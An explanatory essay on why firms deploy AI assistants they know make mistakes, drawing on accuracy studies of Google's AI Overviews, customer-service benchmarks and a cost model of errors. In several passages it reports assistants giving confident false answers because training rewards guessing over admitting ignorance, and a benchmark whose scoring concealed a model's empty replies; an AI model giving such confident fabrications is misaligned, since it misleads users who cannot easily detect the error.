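# Why firms rationally deploy AI assistants they know are unreliable, and what would change it

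## What does it mean to deploy an assistant known to be unreliable?

Google places an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes on the spot, above the links on many of its search result pages. Each summary comes with the warning "AI responses may include mistakes." Google writes in the help page behind the warning, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and that users should check anything important in more than one place. Users cannot turn the feature off. In November 2025 Google was testing a larger warning, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025), and it continued to show the overviews.

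Airlines, shops and phone companies do something similar when they use a chatbot to answer customers' questions about a booking or a bill. An assistant here means any AI system that answers the public in a firm's name, whether it writes search summaries or handles complaints. The puzzle is why a firm that depends on the public's trust would publish answers when it expects some of them to be false. Economists have studied similar puzzles for more than fifty years, in markets for used cars, repairs and medical treatment, and most of their concepts apply here.

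An assistant is unreliable when some of its answers are false and neither the firm nor the user can tell in advance which ones. If a calculator failed on every sum above a million, people could work around it, but they can't work around errors that might turn up in any answer. An unreliable assistant can still be right most of the time. Google's AI Overviews got 91 percent of the questions right in one test, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

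The firm, then, knows what share of answers is wrong, but not whether any single answer is. Google has known since the beginning that the share is above zero. Within weeks of the American launch, it acknowledged "odd and erroneous overviews" in its May 2024 post *AI Overviews*, while complaining of a large number of faked screenshots. *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google told website owners to fact-check all AI-generated text by hand before publishing, because generative models "don't retrieve facts, but predict a likely sequence of words". Google can hardly do that itself on a page that has to appear moments after the question, so it relies on automatic checks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) quotes Google as saying that overviews appear only where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses".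 Google can have that confidence and still know that some overviews will be wrong, just as a motor insurer can be confident about a class of drivers and still be certain that some of them will crash.

"Rational" here means only that a choice is profitable given what the firm expects. Such a choice can leave customers or society worse off, and it can hurt the firm too if its expectations were wrong. It can also benefit everyone. A free, instant answer that is right nine times in ten may well be better than a long wait or no answer at all, and The Decoder points out that the test did not examine whether users would have done better with ordinary search results. Calling an assistant unreliable and its deployment rational therefore does not, by itself, accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

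### Why a fluent answer can be false

Some of an assistant's errors have a basis in its sources. Others are fabrications, usually called "hallucinations", which are confident false statements with no basis in the assistant's sources or the firm's policies. The Decoder retells a case of each. In the first, an overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed with one another. In the second, the overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it drew on the correct website, which lists him as a member.

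The line between misreading a source and inventing a claim is not sharp. When asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google's system found the right tourism page but its overview named the wrong river, and an outsider can hardly tell whether it misread the page or invented the answer. A claim can also be true without support in the cited page, so Xu and colleagues count claims that the page contradicts separately from claims that it does not address. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, uses the term "entity conflation" for answers that are false because the assistant attaches accurate facts about one person or firm to another. These differences matter for fixing errors, because page owners can correct outdated information but have nothing to correct when no source contains the false statement.

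Language models make false statements partly because of how they are first trained. Developers fit a model to an enormous body of text so that it generates likely strings of words. Likely strings mostly have correct spelling and grammar, because these follow patterns the model can learn, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving aside some correction terms, the rate at which a model generates errors is at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements if it had to sort them into valid ones and errors. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, this means that if 20 percent of those in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20 percent wrong. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many do not appear at all, much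 as the number of species a naturalist has seen only once helps estimate how many he has missed.

The theorem covers only the model that comes out of this first stage, and it does not apply to a model that always answers "I don't know". Developers then train the model further, partly to remove falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at the developer OpenAI, argue that fabrications survive this second stage because of how language models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right is then worth 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth none. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

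The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess at 80 percent confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and abstaining, which scores 0, is better. This part of the argument explains developers' habits and is less certain than the theorem. But if it is even roughly right, false answers sound confident partly because of what developers choose to reward, and incentives affect those choices.

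The main technical remedy in use is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes Google's own account of the process. Google's systems take the ranked results for the query, check that they are relevant, and pass snippets from those pages to the model. The model may also run related searches on parts of the question. It then writes the overview from the results and adds links to supporting pages, which the user can open. Retrieval helps a good deal with facts that are missing from the training text or have changed since, such as a shop's new opening hours.

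Even when a system retrieves documents, the model still writes the answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, lists several ways they fail. The passages may be on topic but lack the needed fact, the documents may conflict, or the model may overlook information in the middle of a long text. When the search finds nothing clear, all-or-nothing marking still favours a guess, as Kalai and colleagues note. Most importantly for the economics, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that answering from documents reduces the rate of invented content without eliminating it, and that nothing in the writing marks out an invented date or figure. A support chatbot that answers from a company's own refund policy has the same weakness.

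### What customers can judge, and when

Whether a firm suffers for a false answer depends heavily on whether anyone finds out. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers can learn their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good before they pay, but they learn the quality of an experience good only by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after using it.

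Car repair is the standard case. The car runs again, but its owner cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), an earlier survey of the field, cites a Swiss study of seven major operations. The average person was a third more likely to undergo one of them than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Medical families may differ from other patients in other respects, but this is the pattern one would expect if sellers profit from what buyers do not know. Unlike the car owner, the user of an assistant knows what he needs, which is a true answer, but he may be unable to tell whether he got one.

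Answers from the same assistant can fall into different classes. An opening time is nearly a search good for a user who checks the shop's website beforehand, but a user who doesn't check will discover an error only on finding the shop closed. A refund policy is an experience good with a delay, since the customer learns the truth only after making a claim, when the firm pays or refuses. If a chatbot wrongly denies a refund, the customer may give up without making a claim and never discover the error.

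A medical fact is usually a credence good, because people recover, or fail to, for many reasons, and few will trace the outcome back to a sentence they read on a search page. A claim about a stranger is even more clearly a credence good for the reader, who will probably never meet the person and has no reason to check. The person described would see the falsehood at once, but she did not ask the question and may never see the answer. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that a customer notices an error and traces it to the assistant. It is high for the opening time and close to zero for the claim about a stranger.

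A low *d* invites moral hazard, a seller's temptation to save on effort that the buyer cannot see. A builder may skimp on the insulation behind a finished wall because the owner will see only the paint. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyzes AI in the same way, with a firm that can spend money to make its system more accurate and users who do not observe how much it has spent.

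Adverse selection is about which sellers stay in the market. If buyers cannot tell a good used car from a bad one, they will offer the same middling price for both. Owners of good cars then keep them, leaving mostly bad cars for sale. The maker of a costlier and more accurate assistant could face the same problem if customers could not tell the difference.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on somebody outside the deal. For example, when a bar sells drinks late into the night, the neighbours lose sleep, but neither the bar nor its customers have to take that into account.

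A switching cost is the money, time or effort a customer needs to change supplier. Moving a bank account means redirecting a salary and every regular payment, so people stay for years with banks they complain about. Defaults have the same effect on a smaller scale. For example, Google users who want only plain links can filter for them, but only after running the search.

### Two settings and three kinds of victim

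These ideas apply differently in search and in customer service. In search, advertisers pay and the user doesn't, so the firm has no payment to refund when an answer is wrong and cannot charge the user more for a better one. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular American queries through Google in March and April 2026 and found that advertisements still appeared on pages with an AI overview, sometimes above it. Users also don't ask for these overviews, which appeared on 64.7 percent of queries phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of the rest. Xu and colleagues suggest that less practised searchers may therefore see more of them.

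In customer service, the user has already paid the firm and is usually asking about something it still owes, such as a refund, a repair or a changed booking. The customer cannot take that question to a competitor, and the firm uses the assistant largely to save on staff.

The two settings also differ in who made the assistant. Google is both the developer, the firm that builds the model, and the operator, the firm that puts it to use. An airline often operates a model that another firm developed. The operators in the analysis by De Chiara and colleagues are professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who can check the AI's output before acting on it for a client. In a support chat, normally nobody checks the assistant's answers before the customer reads them.

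A false answer can hurt the user, who may drive to a closed shop or take the wrong dose. It can also hurt the person or business it describes. A German court has already held Google liable for false overview answers (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). If these victims don't use the assistant, the harm to them is an externality, and they cannot punish the firm that deployed it by switching to a competitor.

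The publisher whose page the assistant summarised is also outside the deal, but it loses out even when the summary is accurate, because a reader satisfied by the summary does not visit the page. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages that overviews cited carried display advertising, so many publishers lose income when they lose visits. They also cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent. Greater accuracy would help users and the people whom answers describe, but it would not restore the publisher's visits. It might well reduce them further, since The Decoder reckons that 90 percent accuracy is already enough for most users to skip the underlying page on most searches.

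## How often are these assistants wrong, and can users tell?

The 91 percent figure for Google's AI Overviews comes from a test that the start-up Oumi ran for The New York Times, described in *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the newspaper's article. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model behind its more complex overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions that each have one agreed answer. The share of correct overviews rose from 85 to 91 percent.

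Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully supported the correct answers in Google's overviews. The pages fell short for 37 percent of correct answers in October and 56 percent in February, so the answers became harder to check even as accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent. Overall, about 54 percent of overviews were both correct and fully supported in October (0.85 × 0.63), compared with about 40 percent in February (0.91 × 0.44).

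Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The second objection is stronger. According to The Decoder, OpenAI built SimpleQA for models without internet access, using questions that at least one AI model had failed. Choosing questions this way makes later models look worse than they are, so the error rate on simple everyday searches may well be below 9 percent.

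But the quiz also leaves out searches on which overviews may do worse. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post naming himself the winner of a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the victory. A quiz with settled answers does not test for this kind of manipulation, so its score could be too high or too low for real searches. The improvement between the two rounds is more informative than either score, because the questions stayed the same. It is still a noisy measure, since Oumi used an AI model to mark the answers and Google can give a right and a wrong answer to the same query seconds apart.

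The newspaper article's figure of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour comes from applying the 9 percent to all Google searches, which number more than five trillion a year. That is about 570 million searches an hour, 9 percent of which is about 51 million. But most searches do not produce an overview. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7 percent of their queries, which would reduce the total to about seven million an hour. Even that figure assumes that people's searches resemble the questions in SimpleQA.

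### Unsupported is not the same as false

Xu and colleagues tested whether overviews for trending Google queries were faithful to their own sources. They used a language model to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0 percent of the claims. They contradicted 2.7 percent and disagreed with one another about another 1.4 percent, so 4.1 percent of claims were in conflict with the sources. No cited page addressed the remaining 7.0 percent.

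One overview contradicted the page it cited. It stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another overview stated that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival, which may be true, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS.

The 4.1 percent rate can't be compared directly with Oumi's 9 percent, because Oumi marked one answer per search, while the later study checked each claim in an overview. The average overview contained about 13 claims, so there was roughly one conflicting claim for every two overviews. All the claims were supported in 42 percent of the overviews, but 64 overviews had no supported claims.

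A claim counted as "unsupported" may still be true. The study did not read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms, so a claim that came from a video would count as unsupported. About 60 percent of the problem claims appeared in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, which is unlikely, the total would fall from 11.0 percent to about 5.3 percent. A correct temperature could also count as a contradiction, because Google takes its forecasts from a live feed and the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers' program fetched it.

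A claim can also match its source and be false. The claim about Germain's championship would have passed this test. Matching a source is therefore different from being true, though it matters to a reader who wants to check an answer.

The study looks fairly solid as a measure of fidelity. Two people re-marked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, including all 60 that reported a problem. Its main weakness is that it sampled trending queries, which are not typical, and half of them were about sport. Support was highest for health, at 94.8 percent. Xu and colleagues think Google deliberately takes more care where errors do more damage, which would mean the error rate is partly Google's choice.

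Assistants have done worse on news questions. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded some 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20 percent. The 45 percent includes bad attribution and missing context, so the 20 percent is closer to an error rate. The study covered chatbots that people choose to open, not search overviews, and developers have since replaced the models.

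### Scoring a simulated support conversation

Outsiders can't sample a company's support chats as easily as they can sample search pages, so most of the public evidence on customer service comes from simulations. The best known is tau-bench, built by Sierra, a company that sells customer-service assistants. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a tau-bench task as having a customer with a history and preferences, a goal such as moving a flight to an earlier departure, a database of bookings or orders, and rules on matters like refunds and change fees.

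A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the assistant cannot see. The assistant talks to this customer and uses software tools to look up and change records. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains that in the banking version, a program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one, and the assistant passes only if the two match. No AI judge is involved in 96 of the 97 banking tasks.

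This makes the grading objective, but it mostly covers the assistant's actions. An assistant could misstate a fee and still pass if it then made the right change to the account. In a real chat, the false statement may be the only harm, since a customer may act on it without asking for an account change.

A company also needs to know whether the assistant will get the same request right every time, because thousands of customers may make it. The test measures this with pass^k, the share of tasks that the assistant completes on all of *k* separate tries. If an assistant has an 80 percent chance of success on each try at every task, it scores 80 percent with one try but about 41 percent with four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If it instead always completes 80 percent of the tasks and never completes the rest, it scores 80 percent with one try or four.

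The second assistant is much easier to manage because its operator can find out which requests it fails and send those to a person. Nobody can work around the first assistant's failures in this way, since it might fail on any request, and the gap between the two scores measures this unpredictability.

The gap was large in the banking test. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in March 2026, with about 700 internal documents that the assistant must search while talking to the customer. A task draws on an average of 18.6 of these documents, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026). The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 percent of the tasks on one try and 9.3 percent on all four tries. Searching was only part of the difficulty, since a model given the relevant documents directly still completed only about 40 percent of the tasks.

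Some months later GPT-5.5 completed 37.4 percent of tasks on one try and 20.6 percent on all four tries. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 2 percent on all four, so it could do some tasks dependably. But nearly half of its successes came on tasks that it also failed at least once. Developers have since released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of a firm that ranks models, now lists the banking test among its legacy evaluations. The scores are best read as a record of how assistants handled a large, complicated rulebook in the first half of 2026.

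Scores are much higher on the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, where the assistant receives the rules at the start. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, October 2026) reports a set of results, along with a Japanese version of the test and an audit of the original. The figures below are average percentages of tasks passed on a single try.

| Model and version of the test | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
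|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, English, corrected scoring | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Japanese, repaired tasks | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| Claude Fable 5, Japanese, repaired tasks | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, English, original scoring | 93.3 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, English, corrected scoring | 28.7 | 50.9 | 52.0 |

The last two rows describe the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B. It ended 75 of its 150 airline conversations with an empty reply but still scored 93.3 percent under the original scoring, which treated an empty reply as a technical fault, allowed up to three retries, and then left the conversation out of the average. A company that chose its chatbot from the published scores could have bought one that stopped replying in half of its conversations.

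Yano and colleagues also found that about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. Some had no solution, and others depended on luck, such as when the assistant had to guess which of several payment cards the customer had in mind. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 95.1 percent pass rate in English on the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, so flawed tasks accounted for much of its apparent failure rate in the airline part of the test.

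The simulated customers cause failures too. Yano and colleagues had a model assign fault for the 63 failed retail conversations of GLM-5.2, another leading model, and it attributed 36 to the simulated customer and 23 to the assistant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares human and simulated customers on 165 airline and retail tasks and documents differences in their behavior. A model that passes 85 percent of these tasks could therefore mishandle more or less than 15 percent of a real airline's chats, and the rate depends on which requests the airline lets the assistant handle.

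### Right once and right every time

The gap between one try and many also appears on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. They wrote the 544 prompts in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when each model had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants of a family.

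Two features of this exam limit what it implies for search and customer service. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts on which at least one of five models had failed at least once, so the exam was built from easy questions that had already caused errors. Also, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little in a text chat about a refund. The gap is probably smaller for written questions of similar difficulty.

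The differences between models may matter more to a firm. The gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. The 18 models included the faster ones that developers sell alongside their strongest. The Decoder thinks it likely that Google was running a faster and less capable version of Gemini 3 in search when Oumi tested it. A firm that serves millions of free answers has reason to use a cheap model, so scores for the best models can make the assistant the public uses look better than it is.

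### Do users notice?

Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, searched Google to find out when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The answer in Google's AI overview was that there were "no credible reports" of his death. Punwasi noticed the error without opening a link, because he had just seen a news story about a lawsuit over the death and a Daily Mail headline about it appeared directly under the overview. Someone who had not seen the news and read only the overview would have believed that Hogan was alive.

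Browsing records can show how often people look further. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) used software on the devices of 900 American adults to follow their browsing throughout March 2025. About 18 percent of the searches produced an overview, and the researchers looked at what people did next.

When a search page had an AI overview, people clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1 percent of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of visits with an overview and 16 percent without.

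These data are observational. Questions are more likely than other searches to produce an overview, and people who ask a question may be quicker to stop once they have an answer. The differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits, and the randomised experiment that removed overviews also found that they reduce clicks. The method also introduces some error. The researchers fetched the result pages in April, weeks after most of the searches, so a few people may have seen a different page, and they counted clicks on only the first three cited sources.

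The average click rate of 1 percent on citations does not show that the detection probability, *d*, is also about 1 percent. For an error to count as detected, the user has to come across evidence against the answer, see that the two conflict, and realise that the answer came from the assistant. That evidence can come from a cited source, but also from prior knowledge, a headline lower on the page, a second search or a locked shop door. People may also click more often when an answer looks odd, in which case the click rate for wrong answers would be above the average.

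On the other hand, people who click a citation aren't always checking the answer. Some just want to read more, and would not notice a wrong date in the summary. Opening the links would not always settle whether an answer is right either, since many of the correct answers in Oumi's second round lacked full support. The click data show only that very few people use the citations, which are the main means Google gives them for checking an answer. If users have no other way to discover that a claim is wrong, *d* is therefore likely to be very low.

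Experiments can better measure whether users notice errors, because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues randomly assigned people to research and compare products using either an ordinary search engine or one based on a language model. Those with the language model finished sooner and liked the experience more. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model was right, but many of them also relied on it when it was wrong. In a second experiment, highlighting doubtful passages in colour helped people spot errors considerably more often, so whether users notice errors depends partly on how the answers are presented.

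Long, fluent answers make it harder for users to judge accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. People in experiments have little at stake, and someone about to spend real money might check more carefully. Still, both experiments suggest that even attentive users miss many errors.

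An error that nobody notices is also harder to fix. Tablan and colleagues let a banking assistant keep written lessons from its earlier conversations. With the model Mistral Large, the assistant's success rate rose to 1.6 times its starting level when it was told only whether each conversation had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after each failure. With Claude Sonnet 5, these corrections raised the rate from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. In the test, the assistant was always told correctly whether it had succeeded. A real firm has to rely on complaints and its own checks, so it can't correct errors that customers never discover and it never looks for.

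### Tests that reward guessing

Users can see that an assistant has failed when it replies "I don't know", but often not when it guesses wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers train models for tests on which a blank earns no more than a wrong answer. If so, this training affects users' ability to detect failures as well as the assistants' accuracy, because such tests favour guessing over admitting ignorance.

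Scoring has begun to change since they made that argument in 2025. The current index from Artificial Analysis includes a test of 3,000 knowledge questions that counts twice. Accuracy makes up 10 percent of the whole index, and a separate score for avoiding fabrication makes up 5 percent. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60 percent of the questions and has a 30 percent chance of guessing right on each of the others, and take the fabrication rate to be the share of wrong answers among all the questions it does not get right. Its expected points are then:

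- if it guesses: 10 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) + 5 × 0 = 7.2
- if it abstains: 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 = 11

On accuracy alone, guessing would score 7.2 points and abstaining 6. The extra component reverses that order, so a developer that wants to rank high in the index now has some reason to train its model not to guess.

Developers still have only a weak reason to reduce guessing, because the fabrication score makes up a twentieth of the index. Another test in the same index has twice that weight and counts only correct answers, so wrong guesses don't lower its score. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a fabrication rate 38 percentage points below that of Gemini 3 on the Artificial Analysis index. This drop shows that developers can greatly reduce guessing from one model to the next, but not that the scoring caused the reduction. Firms that offer these models to the public may not want an assistant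 that admits ignorance more often, because their users will notice every "I don't know" but only some of the wrong answers.

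## When does deploying an error-prone assistant pay?

A firm that moves its support chats from staff to an assistant saves a little on every contact, while the extra errors cost it money only occasionally. Let *s* be the average saving per contact after paying for the assistant. Let Δ*e* be the assistant's error rate minus the error rate staff would have had on the same contacts. If staff get 4 percent of answers wrong and the assistant gets 9 percent wrong, Δ*e* is 0.05.

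An error costs the firm nothing unless the customer detects it, which happens with probability *d*. A customer who notices may leave. Call the chance of that *q*, and call the profit the firm would have made on her later purchases *M*. She may also ask the firm to make good her loss. Call that loss *H* and the chance that the firm pays it *r*. A noticed error then costs the firm *qM* + *rH* on average, and deployment is profitable if

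*s* > Δ*e* × *d* × (*qM* + *rH*)

The condition also fits a search engine if *s* stands for the extra revenue from an answer, though *r* is then usually near zero.

In this simple account, deployment is a net benefit to society only if *s* > Δ*e* × *H*. A customer who misses a deadline because of a false answer loses the money whether or not she learns why, so *d* makes no difference. If she takes her business elsewhere, another firm earns roughly what the first one loses. Compensation moves the loss from the customer to the firm without reducing it.

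*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reaches a similar rule for time instead of money. The break-even time per error is the time a tool saves per task divided by the extra errors it lets through per task. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. In money, the break-even cost per error is *s*/Δ*e*. The firm compares this with its own average cost per error, *d* × (*qM* + *rH*), where *H* is the full harm.

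### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant saves $5 per contact and has an extra error rate of 0.05. Customers notice 30 percent of the errors (*d* = 0.3), and 20 percent of those who notice leave (*q* = 0.2), which costs the firm $200 of future margin per lost customer (*M*). An error does $150 of harm (*H*), and the firm compensates one noticed error in ten (*r* = 0.1).

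A noticed error costs the firm 0.2 × $200 + 0.1 × $150 = $55. Customers notice only three errors in ten, so the average error costs the firm $16.50. The assistant makes one extra error in every twenty contacts, which costs the firm $0.83 a contact. It saves the firm $5 a contact, so the firm deploys it. But the extra errors cost customers 0.05 × $150 = $7.50 a contact, of which the firm pays back about 23 cents. This harm exceeds the firm's $5 saving by $2.50 a contact, so from society's standpoint the firm should not deploy the assistant.

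The table changes the example one lever at a time, and then two together.

| Change to the example | Firm's error cost per contact | Does it deploy to save $5? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.83 | Yes |
| Everyone who notices an error leaves (*q* = 1) | $3.23 | Yes |
| Customers notice every error (*d* = 1) | $2.75 | Yes |
| The firm compensates every noticed error (*r* = 1) | $2.85 | Yes |
| Customers notice every error and the firm compensates each one (*d* = 1, *r* = 1) | $9.50 | No |

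No single change stops deployment, because the firm would still avoid most of the cost of its assistant's errors. Seven errors in ten go unnoticed, so most errors would lose the firm no customers even if everyone who noticed one left. If customers noticed every error, four in five would still stay and nine in ten would get no compensation. Compensating noticed errors would be enough by itself only if courts increased damages to cover the unnoticed ones.

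The firm in the example would keep deploying the assistant until its error rate was 30 percentage points above that of the firm's staff, but deployment is worthwhile for society only up to a gap of 3.3 points.

A firm can also be too cautious. Suppose a private bank's clients notice half of all errors, half of those who notice leave, and each client is worth $2,000. With *H* and *r* unchanged, an error costs the bank about $508 and does $150 of harm. If an assistant saved $5 a contact but raised the error rate by 0.02, the extra errors would cost the bank about $10 a contact. The bank would turn it down, even though those errors would do only $3 of harm a contact.

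The value of 0.3 for *d* is a guess, but people do miss failures. *GAUGE* (2026) compares human ratings of simulated support conversations with a mechanical check of whether the assistant completed the task. A panel of three raters judged 40 conversations satisfactory, and 23 of those had failed. This isn't an estimate of *d*, which would require knowing what share of all failed conversations the raters judged satisfactory. Real customers might also notice failures that the raters missed, for example when a refund doesn't arrive.

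### How much does an assistant save?

The saving depends heavily on the share of contacts the assistant resolves. Suppose staff cost $8 a contact and the assistant costs $1, and the assistant takes every contact first and passes those it can't resolve to staff. If it resolves 75 percent, the firm saves 0.75 × $8 − $1 = $5 a contact. If it resolves 35 percent, the firm saves $1.80.

Both rates are realistic. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical model of how to divide work between chatbots and staff, cites a 2023 finding that chatbots resolved 30 to 40 percent of inquiries in most consumer settings. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for an assistant built to answer questions about a referral programme at the company T-Tech. In a randomised test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, the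 assistant closed 80.8 percent without a human operator, compared with 63.3 percent for the scripted bot already in use. Operators spent 30.4 percent less time per customer. Some conversations close unresolved because the customer gives up, but the share of customers who came back within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1 to 28.9 percent.

Analysts who don't sell assistants give less favourable cost figures. *AI Economics Get Awkward in the Contact Center* (Opus Research, 2026) reports an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that an AI contact-centre agent costs $92.90 a day to run and a human $90. For software development, the estimate was $13.39 for an AI agent and about $300 for a human. Opus Research attributes the difference partly to voice, because a phone assistant has to turn speech into text and back fast enough to hold a conversation. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecasts that by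 2030 resolving a customer's issue with AI will cost more than $3, which is more than it costs with many offshore human agents.

Neither figure is conclusive. Opus Research calls the $92.90 a snapshot, and text chat is cheaper than voice. But *s* may be close to zero for a firm with low-paid staff. In the *Customer Service Operations* model, the best level of spending on a chatbot rises with wages, and all-human service is the better choice when wages are low and development is expensive.

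Checking the assistant's work also reduces the saving. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, human oversight makes up 70 to 75 percent of the variable cost of running an AI customer-service agent in banking, and computing only 20 to 25 percent. The Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes such oversight at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, where a human agent monitored the AI agent and stepped in when it could not do the job well.

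Moral hazard arises because the firm decides how much checking to buy. Suppose a reviewer in the worked example would cost $1 per contact and catch 80 percent of the extra errors, or 0.04 errors per contact. The reviewer would spare customers $6 of harm per contact but save the firm only 0.04 × $16.50 = $0.66. Since that is less than the $1 cost, the firm does not hire the reviewer.

The choice of model also depends on how much of an error's cost the firm bears. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models by what an error costs the user. On hard mathematics questions, the slower models that reason before answering were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.20. If every minute of delay cost $10, the threshold rose to $100. At that threshold, a firm in the example that loses $16.50 per error would choose the fast model, while one that bore the full $150 would choose the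 slow one. The comparison is rough, because a support chat is not a mathematics test and few customers value their time at $600 an hour.

T-Tech's developers faced a small version of this choice when deciding how much their assistant should reason. With reasoning switched off, a judge model flagged 15.3 percent of the assistant's answers for unsupported statements, contradictions or broken rules. The share was 8.6 percent with a cap on reasoning. Removing the cap lowered it only to 8.4 percent and increased the computing for the longest conversations by over a third, and the developers kept the cap. Their stated target is about as close as a public document comes to giving the error rate a firm will accept. They aimed to automate more conversations while keeping critical errors below 5 percent of the conversations experts reviewed, and the assistant's rate was 0.7 percent.

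### When is it worth having despite its errors?

If an error in the worked example did $20 of harm instead of $150, the expected harm would be $1 a contact, and both the firm and society would gain from deployment. Some errors do little harm. For example, a wrong answer about which aisle has the light bulbs wastes a minute or two of a shopper's time. The firm would make the same decision whether an error did $20 or $150 of harm, so its decision is a poor guide to whether the stakes are low.

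Deploying an assistant is also more worthwhile when queues are long, because it saves customers time, which the simple account ignores. An instant answer can be worth more to the customer than it saves the firm. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports that people who called the tax agency and chose to speak to an agent waited about 31 minutes on average. At $20 an hour, that wait costs the caller about $10. Added to the $5 saving, this would outweigh the $7.50 of harm in the worked example. The agency received more than 32 million calls in a year, and just over 10 million reached an agent. For some of the other callers, the alternative to an assistant was no answer.

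Human staff give wrong answers too. When the Canadian auditors made 167 test calls with general tax questions, agents correctly answered 54 percent of the questions about business taxes, 56 percent of those about benefits, and only 17 percent of those about individual taxes. An assistant that got half of the individual-tax questions right would have an extra error rate of −0.33, so it would do less harm than the staff even before counting the wait.

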